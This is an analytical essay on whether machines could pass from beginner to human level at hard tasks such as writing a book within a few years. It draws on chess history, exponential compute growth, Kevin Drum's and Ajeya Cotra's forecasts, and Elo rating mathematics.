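# Why machines may reach human level at hard tasks such as writing a book suddenly, after long apparent incompetence

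## The argument from chess to the book

For decades chess programs lost to strong human players, and some observers concluded that mastering the game would require a mind like ours. Then in 1997 a machine beat the world champion. The argument from chess to the book extends that history to tasks that most people consider much harder, such as writing a good book. On this view, machines may write poor prose for decades and then, within a few years, write as well as the best authors.

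Forecasters care about this because it bears on a common habit, that of judging how far off a skill is by how badly machines perform today. If the argument holds, a bad performance says little about the number of years left. It has four premises:

1. The capacity of machines grows exponentially, which means that it doubles again and again over roughly equal periods. Capacity covers computing power and the efficiency with which methods and data use it.
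2. The task needs a finite amount of capacity, however large.
3. More capacity yields more skill at the task.
4. Human skill at the task fills a narrow band. The human range, from a beginner to the best human, is short beside the distance that machines must climb to reach the beginner.

The conclusion is that machines spend most of their history below the human range and then pass through it quickly. Premises 1 and 2 guarantee only that enough capacity will eventually exist, provided the growth lasts, and premise 3 links that capacity to performance. The claim that machines pass through the human range quickly depends heavily on premise 4. Someone who accepts only the other three can still expect machines to take half a century to go from beginner to master.

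The machine that writes is a language model, a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by predicting one token after another. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, a rough measure of the computing power behind a model. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a narrower body of text or feedback, such as the works of a single novelist. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, though chess hardly needed one because every game ends in a result.

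### Chess as the yardstick

Chess came first because people had always seen it as the real test of the intellect, a view that Monty Newborn, a computer scientist and veteran of computer chess, recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Monty Newborn* (2013). In 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years for a computer to defeat the champion: IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov on 11 May 1997, in the six-game match covered in Hoekenga's *Mind over Machine*. Simon was right about the direction of progress but wrong about the date by three decades, so the chess story shows the errors of optimists as well as sceptics.

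Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, made the best-known sceptical error in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, where he guessed that there would never be a chess program that could beat everyone. He thought a program that strong would have to be generally intelligent and as temperamental as a person. If invited to play, it might reply, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

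Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, discussed the passage in his *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after Kasparov beat Deep Blue in 1996 and before the rematch. Davis considered the prediction already thoroughly disproved, since Deep Blue could beat almost anyone but could not have answered the question "What is checkmate?" Yet he thought Hofstadter was right at a deeper level, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak. Kasparov lost the rematch a year later, which removed that support for Hofstadter's view, but Davis had already said that a reasoner who can abstract would keep far greater creative powers whatever the result.

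Hofstadter's mistake bears on premise 2. He inferred what a machine would need from how people play. Deep Blue succeeded by a different method, examining 200 million positions a second, so the human method did not set a lower limit on the capacity the task requires. Someone who says a good novel takes a lifetime of experience may be making the same inference. But writing a novel, unlike chess, has no fixed rules and no definite result to search for, so it is far from obvious that a comparable shortcut exists.

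Hofstadter was unimpressed by Kasparov's defeat. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes him as saying, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" In his view, nobody had learned anything from the machine about how Kasparov understands a board. Others changed the test. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*, the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord was among those who did, and he thought the true test was the ability to create, for example by writing fiction.

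Language models later changed Hofstadter's mind about a good deal. In Kim's podcast interview *Doug Hofstadter*, he rejected the claim that chatbots produce only meaningless symbols. He argued that words have meaning when they track things in the world coherently over a long time, and that the words of these systems now largely do. Meaning, he said, implies ideas, ideas imply thinking, and thinking brings some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said that nobody knows where on it we stand. He had also just seen ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, "prove" that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd, which is false for *n* = 1. These remarks neither vindicate nor retract his guess about chess. The concession matters here because it concerns language, which books are made of, and because Deep Blue had not persuaded him.

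### Rising water and the second half of the chessboard

The roboticist Hans Moravec devised the picture that people still use to describe the order in which machines match human skills. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) described a "landscape of human competence" with arithmetic and rote memorization in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He compared advancing computer performance to water slowly flooding this landscape. The flood had displaced human calculators and record clerks half a century earlier and had reached the foothills by the time he wrote. He expected it to cover the peaks within another fifty years if it kept rising at the same rate.

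Moravec based the picture on an estimate of the brain's computing power. Robot vision programs needed about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to do the work of a human retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put its power at 100 million MIPS. Deep Blue, when playing chess, had the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS, one thirtieth of that. He took this as confirmation of his estimate, because Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But he had no independent measurement of that efficiency, and one tenth or one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, so the agreement adds little support.

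Moravec's account of the slow start is stronger. General computer power grew a hundred thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, but the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS because research groups multiplied and bought cheaper machines. Chess was the visible exception because its prestige attracted computer companies, which supplied their largest machines. Premise 1 therefore needs the added condition that the capacity reaches the people working on the task.

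Moravec did not say where a book would lie in this landscape. The altitudes roughly measure how well evolution prepared people for a skill, not how hard people find it. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, makes the same point by suggesting that people may simply be bad at chess, even Magnus Carlsen, the strongest player of his generation, whom the free program Stockfish would easily beat. The better suited we are to a task, the longer machines will need to catch up. Calling a book "harder than chess" is thus ambiguous. A novelist draws on language and a sense of other people, both old human strengths, which suggests that a book lies well above the foothills, even if most of us find it easier to write a passable story than to play a passable endgame.

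The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil illustrates the timing in the argument with the legend of a reward paid in grain: one grain on the first square of a chessboard, two on the second, four on the third, and so on to the sixty-fourth. The first thirty-two squares together hold 2³² − 1 grains, about 4.3 billion, which is a large but imaginable heap. The thirty-third square alone holds one grain more than all of them. Because the number doubles on every square, almost all the grain is on the second half of the board. In this analogy, computing power spent decades on the first half.

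The grains stand for capacity, however, and premise 3 is needed to link capacity to skill. In chess, skill grew much less dramatically than the image of the grains suggests. Players measure strength by Elo rating, a scale on which a 100-point lead means an expected score of 64%. Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, published a graph of the best programs' ratings that is nearly straight for more than thirty years, while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. The figures in Moravec's *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* fit this pattern, with ratings rising from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, or some 46 points a year. Each doubling of capacity added about the same modest gain. If writing behaves like this, skill will not explode in the second half of the board, and machines will reach human level quickly only if the range of human skill is narrow.

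### Kevin Drum's version

The American journalist Kevin Drum combined these points for a general readership in a magazine article in 2013 and a longer one in 2017. The first compared the growth of computing to filling Lake Michigan, whose volume in fluid ounces, ConservativeHome reported, equals the brain's calculations per second. The Daily Beast's *The Robots Are Coming!* (2013) reprinted a passage in which Drum wrote that computers had gone from a trillionth of the power of a human brain to a billionth, then a millionth, then a thousandth, and that none of it had felt like progress toward artificial intelligence. Even a thousandth of a brain, about a hamster's worth, is "a bit of a joke". Each of these steps multiplied computing power by a thousand, or ten doublings, and one more step of the same size would reach the power of a human brain.

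Drum inferred from this that examples of AI should look weak shortly before it reaches human level. In Mother Jones' *Who Will Own Our Future Robot Overlords?*, he wrote that readers always want examples of AI, and writers can offer only driverless cars and Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He counted these weak examples as signs of "how close we are", but granted in the same post that he had not proved anything, "not by a mile".

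He was right to grant it. A feeble example fits Drum's account, but it fits equally well with the view that machines will need another century or never get there, because the early stretch looks the same in every case. The observation answers the objection that human level must be far off because machines are bad at this now, but it gives no reason to expect human level soon. That would require rates of improvement. Drum did offer some in Mother Jones (2017), such as Google's report that it had cut its speech recognition error rate from 8.5 to 4.9 percent in ten months.

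In the 2017 article, Drum also predicted that visible progress toward AI would begin around 2025, that machines would have a tenth of the brain's power a decade later, and that full human-level AI would follow a decade after that, seeming to have arrived overnight. He drew on a survey of machine-learning researchers by a team from Oxford and Yale to predict that machines could fully replace novelists in the 2040s, along with workers such as surgeons and police officers.

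Much of the article answers sceptics. Some said that physics would soon stop the doubling, and Drum replied that engineers had other ways to add power. They could use specialised chips, such as Google's newest, which Google said was up to 30 times faster than an Intel processor at machine learning, or parallel designs, such as the fastest computer of 2017, which had more than ten million cores. Others had heard the promises before, and he pointed out that the early optimists could not have succeeded, because the mainframes of the 1970s had about a billionth of the brain's processing power. He said that a computer of roughly human power now existed, at a cost of over $100 million. Within ten years he expected the price to fall below $1 million and thousands of teams to be trying out software on such machines. He dismissed the question of whether the result would "really" be intelligent as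 a philosophers' quibble, since an employer cares only about what the machine does. Some objected that earlier waves of automation had always created new jobs, and he answered that machines as capable as people would take the new jobs too. This last answer is about what happens after such machines arrive, so it doesn't support his prediction of when they will.

In a companion post for Mother Jones (2017), Drum compared people who list AI's present failures to people who laughed at the Newcomen steam engine of 1712. The engine was inefficient and kept breaking down, and the laughter seemed justified for three or four decades, until James Watt improved it. The comparison is vivid but selective, because people have also laughed at machines that never worked.

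Premise 3 is the weakest part of Drum's case, as he recognised. In *Human Power Computers Are Not Too Far Over the Horizon* (Mother Jones, 2018), he called software "almost certainly the gating item". He guessed that affordable computers of human power were about a decade away and true AI two or three decades away. By his estimates, then, computers could be powerful enough for ten years or more before the skill appeared, and the length of that gap would depend on discoveries that no one can predict from a doubling curve. He argued that cheap machines would multiply the number of researchers looking for those discoveries.

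### Three meanings of "sudden"

Drum's "overnight" combines several things that need different evidence. For example, a boy whose mother is 165 centimetres tall and whose father is 170 might grow five centimetres a year in his early teens. After about fourteen years of being shorter than both parents, he would go from his mother's height to his father's in a single year. This is a fast crossing, because the gap between their heights is small, even though his growth is steady. If he instead grew fifteen centimetres that year, three times his usual rate, that would be a jump, meaning progress well above the earlier trend. An aunt who last saw him two years ago would be surprised in either case, but his parents might not be if they measured him every few months.

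Establishing a jump requires a long series of measurements, so that there is a trend to exceed. Establishing a fast crossing requires knowing where the human range begins and ends, and establishing a surprise requires knowing what observers predicted beforehand. The four premises, if true, imply a fast crossing. They imply a surprise only if people extrapolate from the performance they see and ignore the capacity beneath it. They don't imply a jump, because steady doubling gives no reason to expect one. Drum's opening anecdote in 2017 did describe a jump, though. Google Translate improved almost overnight because Google had switched to a new machine-learning method, which is a different mechanism from the slow filling of a lake.

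Chess and Go programs progressed differently. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) reports a finding by Katja Grace, a researcher on AI forecasting, that chess programs took about fifty years to get from beating the worst human players to beating the best. This progress was slow and had no large jump, yet it still surprised those who had thought like Hofstadter. Go programs took twenty years to go from being weaker than children playing under heavy handicaps to being stronger than any human. The last stage, from never having won a game against a professional to beating the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, took six months. Grace counts that stage as a big leap after gradual progress. Go is therefore a better precedent than chess for anyone who expects machines to learn to write a book quickly, and chess is evidence against premise 4 even though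 the argument started from it.

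## Why exponential growth turns a hard task into a short wait

The first two premises of the argument are that capacity keeps doubling and that the task needs a finite amount of it. Together they give a formula for the wait. Call the capacity that the task needs *D*, the capacity that machines have now *C*, and the doubling time *T*, which is the time capacity takes to double. After *t* years capacity will have doubled *t*/*T* times, so it will stand at *C* × 2^(*t*/*T*). The task comes within reach when that number equals *D*, and solving for *t* gives:

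wait = *T* × log₂(*D*/*C*)

The base-2 logarithm of a number is how many doublings it takes to reach that number from 1, so log₂(8) is 3. Closing a thousandfold shortfall takes almost exactly ten doublings, and closing a millionfold shortfall takes about twenty.

Suppose that writing a good book takes a million times the capacity of championship chess. (The million is only an example, since nobody has measured the ratio.) A millionfold increase is about twenty doublings. If capacity doubles every 18 months, that takes about 30 years, so a machine that writes good books would arrive in about 2027, counting from Deep Blue's win in 1997. If capacity grows fivefold a year, it doubles every 5.2 months and the wait is under nine years.

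When capacity doubles at regular intervals, making a task a thousand times harder adds about ten doublings to the wait, however hard the task was to begin with. Making it a million times harder adds about twenty. Most people would guess that such a task is extremely far off, and they would be right if engineers added the same fixed amount of capacity every year.

### Filling the lake

Drum's Lake Michigan example applies this formula. Someone pours one fluid ounce of water into the empty lake in 1940, the year Drum gives for the first programmable computer, according to ConservativeHome. The amount of water then doubles every 18 months. The lake holds about 4,930 cubic kilometres, or 1.7 × 10¹⁷ fluid ounces, so filling it from a single ounce takes 57 doublings. That takes about 86 years, so the lake is full around the end of 2025.

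| Years before the lake is full | Share of the lake | Average depth of water |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | one millionth | 0.08 mm |
| 15 | one thousandth | 8 cm |
| 7.5 | 3% | 2.7 m |
| 3 | one quarter | 21 m |
| 1.5 | one half | 43 m |

After 55 years of pouring, the water is about as deep as a sheet of paper is thick. Drum describes 2010 as "a few inches of water here and there", which matches the second row. A visitor to the shore that year could reasonably have concluded that the project had failed.

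Drum's match between the lake's fluid ounces and the brain's calculations per second is looser than it sounds. Wood (2013), in *Your Brain = Lake Michigan*, gave Drum's figure for the brain as 10 petaflops, or 10¹⁶ calculations per second. That many fluid ounces would fill only about a seventeenth of the lake. An error that large would ruin most calculations, but with exponential growth it changes the wait by only four doublings, or six years.

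The picture shows how big the lake is, so a viewer can see how much water is needed to fill it. With a skill such as writing, forecasters can measure the water but have to guess the size of the lake.

### Drum's dates and what happened

In 2013 Drum expected the average computer to reach 10 petaflops by 2025, according to Wood, and predicted AI as smart as humans for 2040, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The fifteen years in between left time to develop the software. The two dates were easy to confuse. Marketplace's *Why we could all be replaced by robots in the near future* (2013), for example, told its audience that robots would take all our jobs by 2025.

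Four years later, Drum's date for human-level AI had barely changed, but he expected the hardware much later. His 2017 timetable in Mother Jones goes from a tenth of the brain's power in about 2035 to human level in about 2045, which implies a doubling every three years, half the pace in his lake example. Yet he also expected the price of a computer with the brain's power to fall a hundredfold within ten years, which implies that computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, and he did not reconcile the two rates.

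Whether the lake filled on time depends on the computer. Ordinary personal computers in 2025 performed a few trillion calculations per second, thousands of times short of Drum's figure. The largest machines had passed it long before. *the singularity* (2025), a blog post on that June's ranking of supercomputers, gives the leader, El Capitan, as 1.742 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, about 170 times Drum's estimate for the brain. Kotak, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, wrote that 2025 had "been and gone" and that Lake Michigan had filled up, which was true of supercomputers but not of ordinary personal computers.

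Drum expected visible progress around 2025, and it came a little early, with ChatGPT at the end of 2022. His companion post for Mother Jones predicted the first "crude but real" AI within ten years, by 2027, and that prediction looks accurate so far. The dates for human-level AI are still in the future. But he was partly lucky, because he was extrapolating the progress of chips, and most of the growth since then has come from other sources.

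### How fast capacity has grown

According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, the training compute of the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, a total factor of roughly 10,000. The 90% confidence interval is fourfold to sixfold a year, which puts the wait in the millionfold example between about eight and ten years. Training compute for AI models in general has grown at a similar pace since 2010, 4.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI attributes most of that growth to higher spending.

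The dashboard's other figures show how large that part is. The cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the observed fivefold. Of some 2.4 doublings a year, about 1.8 come from bigger budgets and 0.6 from better value in chips, though the split is rough because the figures don't cover exactly the same period. If budgets stayed flat, the example's twenty doublings would take about 35 years.

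Moore's law, under which chips double in power every couple of years, therefore accounts for the smaller part of the growth. Even that part is uneven. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Anyone who had measured *T* over the flat period would have concluded that hardware progress had ended.

Better methods are the remaining source of capacity. If researchers find a way to train a model to the same standard with half the operations, they gain one doubling without buying anything. Forecasters multiply this efficiency by the actual computing power and call the product effective compute. Efficiency is much harder to measure than spending, and a mistake about it spoiled the best-known forecast of this kind.

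### What a wrong number costs

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, published her Biological Anchors report in 2020. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the report with what followed. To estimate when AI would be as capable as a person, Cotra used a more detailed version of the waiting-time formula. The most advanced model at the time, OpenAI's GPT-3, had taken about 10²³ operations to train. For *D*, she took a weighted average of several guesses from biology. Some started from the computing power of a human brain, and another added up all the computation in the nervous systems of all animals over evolutionary history. The distance came to a factor of about 10¹², or about forty doublings, and her central forecast fell in the 2050s.

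The strange guesses about *D* had little effect on the forecast, though they attracted most of the criticism. The highest and lowest roughly cancelled out, and the essay reports that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. The error came from the growth rate. Cotra's inputs had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year. In 2025, John Crox reviewed a later version of the model, built by the researcher Tom Davidson. Using Epoch AI's data and projections, Crox put the growth at 10.7-fold a year, with 3.6-fold coming from computing power and threefold from better methods. Forty doublings take about 22 years at Cotra's rate and under 12 at Crox's. When Crox put his rates into Davidson's version, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

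Almost the whole error came from underestimating how fast methods would improve. Cotra had assumed that efficiency would rise by about 30% a year, while Crox's figure was 200%. She had relied mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition programs dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best of 2012. The newest needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra then assumed a slower pace, because researchers can tune their methods to a narrow test but have no such test for human-level AI. Later work found that the apparent speed of improvement varies tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Cotra had said that she spent less time on her efficiency figure than on any other number.

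The estimate of threefold a year should carry the same warning. It describes the leading general models over a few years, and nobody has measured how quickly the computation needed to write a good chapter is falling.

Cotra's experience follows from the formula, in which the wait grows in proportion to *T* but only logarithmically with *D*. If the true *D* is a thousand times the estimate, the date moves by ten doublings, which take 15 years at 18 months each and a little over four years at fivefold annual growth. If the true *T* is three times the estimate, the wait triples. The rate of growth therefore usually matters more to the date than the difficulty of the task, as long as *D* is finite and the growth lasts. This makes it odd that arguments about whether machines will ever write well so often focus on how hard writing is.

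In a related criticism, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that the model was overconfident because it used single fixed values instead of ranges for core quantities such as the rate of improvement in methods. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those forecasters now consider typical.

### Why the growth may slow

About three quarters of the doublings come from bigger budgets, so the argument that growth will slow is mainly about money. If training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, a company that spends $1 billion on a model today would have to spend about $43 billion on a successor in three years, and over $500 billion on one in five.

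The leading laboratories have grown this fast partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded faster than the world's total AI compute, and that much of that total is still outside the top laboratories. Within a few years they may hold much more of it, and their growth would then depend on how many chips the industry can make. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the laboratories' compute grew 2.5-fold a year, it would double every nine months, and the wait for the millionfold task would rise from under nine years to about fifteen.

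Even 2.5-fold annual growth is expensive. Chips improve by 49% a year, so spending on them would have to rise by about two thirds a year to supply the rest. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. If it grew by two thirds every year, it would exceed the world economy's present annual output in a little over nine years.

Some of the recent growth also came from longer training runs, which have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 each year and will soon reach a limit. A run that goes on too long ends up using old chips and methods, and Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. On the current trend, the leading models reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. Without longer runs, growth slows from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, which adds about two years to the wait in the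 example. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, but they would again face the problem of paying for them.

Electricity also limits growth. The largest data centres now draw nearly a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes. Data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, so six doublings without any gain in efficiency would take nearly all of it. Data may be a tighter limit for writing than for other skills, because larger models need more text and the stock of good human prose grows slowly. In mathematics or programming, a developer can have a model produce its own practice material and check the answers automatically, but there is no automatic way to check whether a novel is good.

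Even if all this is true, growth may slow too late to matter for tasks that machines are close to mastering. A gigawatt data centre takes only about two years to build, and Epoch AI judges that the main trends appear set to continue through 2030. Four more years of fivefold growth would multiply training compute by 625, which is about nine doublings, and threefold yearly gains from better methods would add about six more. Methods could also keep improving for a while without hardware growth. If hardware froze tomorrow and efficiency still tripled every year, twenty doublings would take under 13 years. That estimate is optimistic, because researchers discover better methods by training models, and they would discover fewer on frozen hardware.

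Drum told the sceptics of 2017 that engineers would find other ways to add computing power when Moore's law faltered. He has been right for nearly a decade, chiefly because companies were willing to pay for it. The amount they are willing to pay cannot keep growing 3.5-fold a year for another decade. Machines could plausibly master a task about fifteen doublings away before such limits slow growth, but the date for a task thirty doublings away depends on growth that nobody has good grounds to predict.

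Even a mild slowdown in growth can make a forecast wrong by many years. If the first doubling takes 5.2 months and each later one takes 10% longer than the one before, twenty doublings take about 25 years, compared with under nine at a steady rate. If each takes 20% longer, they take about 80 years. If growth stops after ten doublings, machines will never reach a task that needs twenty by that route, and we could not have predicted this from any value of *T* measured during the years of growth.

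### When *D* is not a number

The formula also applies only if a task's difficulty can be measured as an amount of computation, which isn't always true. For example, no amount of computing power will recover the contents of a burned letter, so a biography that depends on the letter will have a gap whether a person or a machine writes it.

More often, *D* exists but depends on the method as well as the task. A machine could in principle play perfect chess by following every possible game to its end, but there are something like 10¹²⁰ games. Starting from Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second, that method needs about 350 more doublings, or over 500 years at 18 months each, and physical limits would have stopped the growth long before then. Deep Blue won because its designers had it examine a tiny fraction of the possibilities and estimate the rest. This better method cut *D* by a factor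 of around 10¹⁰⁰, which makes a thousandfold error small by comparison.

For some methods *D* is infinite. A program that chooses each word based only on the two words before it could learn from more text if it had more computing power, and its phrases would become more natural. But it would still lose track of who was speaking halfway down the page, because nothing in its design carries that information forward. A modern language model can take a long stretch of earlier text into account, so it doesn't have this limit. We don't know whether the present method has some less obvious limit that keeps it from writing a good novel, and we can't find out from the doubling of computing power alone.

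Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made this objection to Cotra's forecast. He distrusted her guesses at *D* and expected a new approach to make the whole calculation irrelevant, much as no amount of effort with the methods of 1900 would have produced the aeroplanes of 1920. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* replies that no such break has come and that progress since 2020 has tracked effective compute quite well. This reply is only partly convincing, because since 2024 developers have also gained a great deal by letting models use more computation on each answer, which Cotra's calculation left out. The essay dismisses this change as too small to be the break Yudkowsky had in mind, but other readers of the same history think it is that break.

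Yudkowsky concluded from his objection that an unknown *D* can bring the date forward as well as push it back, which people who doubt the formula tend to miss. If the existing method would take until the 2050s, or would never succeed, researchers have a strong incentive to look for another, and they might find one sooner. For a book, the relevant *D* is that of the least demanding method anyone has found so far. It can fall by a factor of a thousand in a year when someone has a good idea, then stay the same for a decade.

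## How long machines take to pass from beginner to champion

The time machines take to go from beginner to champion at a task depends on how much skill each doubling of capacity adds and on how far apart the beginner and the champion are. Chess offers the best measurements of both, because players have long rated one another on a common scale and have played against programs since the 1960s.

### Steady ratings and sudden wins

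An Elo rating means nothing by itself. Only the difference between two ratings counts, and it predicts the score that one player should expect against the other. If a player's rating is *d* points above the opponent's, then:

expected score per game = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as zero. For equal players, *d* is zero, so 10⁰ is 1 and the formula gives an expected score of one half. A rating lead of 200 points gives 0.76, a lead of 400 gives 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. For the weaker player, *d* is negative, and the expected score is one minus the stronger player's.

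The same gain in rating therefore changes the results a lot between players of similar strength and hardly at all between players who are far apart. Suppose a program gains 50 points every year and always plays the same human, whose rating stays fixed.

| Years before or after equality | Rating difference | Program's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 before | −1,000 | 0.3% |
| 15 before | −750 | 1.3% |
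| 10 before | −500 | 5% |
| 5 before | −250 | 19% |
| equality | 0 | 50% |
| 5 after | +250 | 81% |
| 10 after | +500 | 95% |
| 15 after | +750 | 98.7% |

In the first ten years of the table, the program gains 500 points and its score rises only to 5%. In the ten years around equality, it gains another 500 points and its score rises from 19% to 81%. A graph of the score is S-shaped even though the program improves by the same number of points each year. Someone following the ratings could have predicted the date of equality long in advance, but wins and losses alone would have shown little change for the first decade.

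Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in his December 2025 essay *Horses* that chess programs had gained 50 rating points a year for decades. By his account, a grandmaster in 2000 could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later the same grandmaster would lose 90%.

His general point is right, but the numbers are inconsistent. An expected score of 90% requires a lead of 382 points, so a program that goes from scoring 10% to scoring 90% has to gain about 763. At 50 points a year, that takes a little over 15 years. The largest rise possible in ten years at that rate is from 19% to 81%, as in the table. Jones's rise would take ten years only if the program gained 76 points a year.

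The date is also wrong. Deep Blue had already beaten Kasparov 3½–2½ in 1997, though on hardware IBM had built for the purpose. A press report excerpted in ArtsJournal's *Chess* described the period after that match as an "unexpected equilibrium" between the top players and the computers, which it called disappointing for AI enthusiasts. Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken the title from Kasparov, drew 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior in 2003. A player who could expect to score 90% would have taken about seven of the eight points against Deep Fritz. Kramnik and Kasparov were also the two strongest humans, so an ordinary grandmaster would have done worse. If programs drew level with the champions in about 2002 and had been gaining 50 rating points a year, the champions had a 90% advantage in the mid-1990s, and an ordinary grandmaster had one several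 years earlier. The swing did happen, but it began earlier and took longer than Jones says.

### What ten times the computing power buys

In 2018, Princeton CITP published computer scientist Ed Felten's graph of chess ratings, which is nearly a straight line. Felten used it to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine that can design better machines sets off runaway improvement. He supposed that designing machines might be like chess, so that exponential gains in the designer's intelligence would bring only linear gains in its designs. In his mathematical version, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, so after a time *T* it reaches roughly *T* log *T*, which grows barely faster than a straight line. He found this very plausible but did not claim to know it.

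Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compiled a history of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. They found that ratings rose by an average of 37.6 points a year, while the computing power behind the programs grew by 38% a year. Ten times the computing power went with 242 more rating points. The Deep Blue team had expected about 200 when it was planning the hardware to beat Kasparov. For Go, the figure was 246. Thompson and colleagues found a similar pattern in weather forecasting, where ten times the computing power reduced the error in three-day-ahead temperature forecasts by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit.

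Thompson and colleagues also concluded that computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings, leaving 12% for everything else, including better programs. That probably overstates hardware's contribution, because computing power and program quality rose over the same sixty years, and it is hard to separate their effects with a regression. According to a study they cite, a modern chess program would have reached Kasparov's level on a single personal computer of 1994. Doubling only the hardware makes a program 30 to 60 points stronger, according to *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, an essay from AI Impacts, the forecasting group to which Katja Grace belongs. Thompson's figure of 242 points for a tenfold increase in computing power is equivalent to 73 per doubling. By that comparison, hardware alone supplied between two fifths and four fifths of the gain, and better programs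 supplied the rest.

Premise 3, that more capacity yields more skill, still holds, but more weakly than the argument from chess to writing a book might suggest, because capacity had to grow exponentially just to keep chess ratings rising steadily. If capacity had grown by a fixed amount each year, progress in chess would have become very slow long before Deep Blue.

Some of Felten's readers objected that he had chosen a scale that makes progress look slow. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) explains that Elo is a logarithmic scale of a quantity called Bradley–Terry strength. A player's chance of winning equals that player's strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths, as in a lottery where each player's strength is the number of tickets they hold. Every 400 Elo points multiply the number of tickets by ten, so 242 points multiply it by four. Measured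 this way, ten times the computing power makes a program four times as strong, which sounds like a much bigger improvement.

In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, Felten granted that the two scales make identical predictions. Exponentiating a measure turns a straight line into an exponential curve, and taking logarithms turns it back. He preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before this debate, and because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. A commenter, Sami Liedes, replied that games only rank players, so any numbers attached to the ranking are arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably correct for chess, but thought other tasks had natural measures, such as the error rate in recognising images.

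The choice between these scales does not affect when machines are judged to overtake people, because both give the same expected score. The score is also easier to apply to writing than a rating is. Readers can choose between a machine's chapter and a novelist's, and if the machine improved steadily on the underlying scale, the share who chose its chapter would follow the same S-shaped curve. Low shares in the early years would then be of little help in predicting when the machine would equal the novelist.

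What happens after equality does depend on the measure. Fogelson and colleagues prove that on any measure with an upper limit, such as the win rate against humans, a developer with a fixed budget eventually catches up with one whose budget grows exponentially, if both benefit from better chips and methods. This has already happened in chess, where a cheap smartphone can beat the world champion. On a measure without a limit, the bigger spender can stay ahead permanently. A publisher who needs a competent thriller is using a measure with a limit, so cheap machines would serve as well as expensive ones soon after the expensive ones succeeded.

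Chess ratings may have a limit, because nobody can play better than perfectly. Felten argued this with the example of a player, Alice, who makes a less than optimal move once in every hundred. If each player makes fifty moves in a game, she plays about half her games without error. Against a perfect opponent she should score 50% in those games, so even if she loses all the others she scores 25% overall, which puts her rating no more than about 200 points below perfection. Ken Regan's research on the best programs' error rates suggested a ceiling of around 3600. Princeton CITP rated the program Stockfish at about 3400 at the time, and Felten expected progress to level off within a few years. By July 2020 the best program on one rating list had reached 3558. The highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, so if Regan is right the best human was about 700 points short of perfect play.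 That gap helps explain why programs passed the champions without slowing down. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how much better a novel could be than the best existing ones.

### Looking for jumps

A steady average over sixty years could still hide an occasional jump. AI Impacts has searched for jumps in chess and in many other technologies, and measures their size in years. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* calculates how long the previous rate of progress would have taken to produce the latest advance, then subtracts the years that actually passed. In its example, a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. Gaining those 200 units would have taken a hundred years at the old rate but took five, so the development was a 95-year jump.

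The researchers record every jump of ten years or more and call those of a hundred years or more large. They call a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it. They do not count a leap that follows a long stagnation and only makes up the lost ground, because the average rate over the whole period would have produced the same result.

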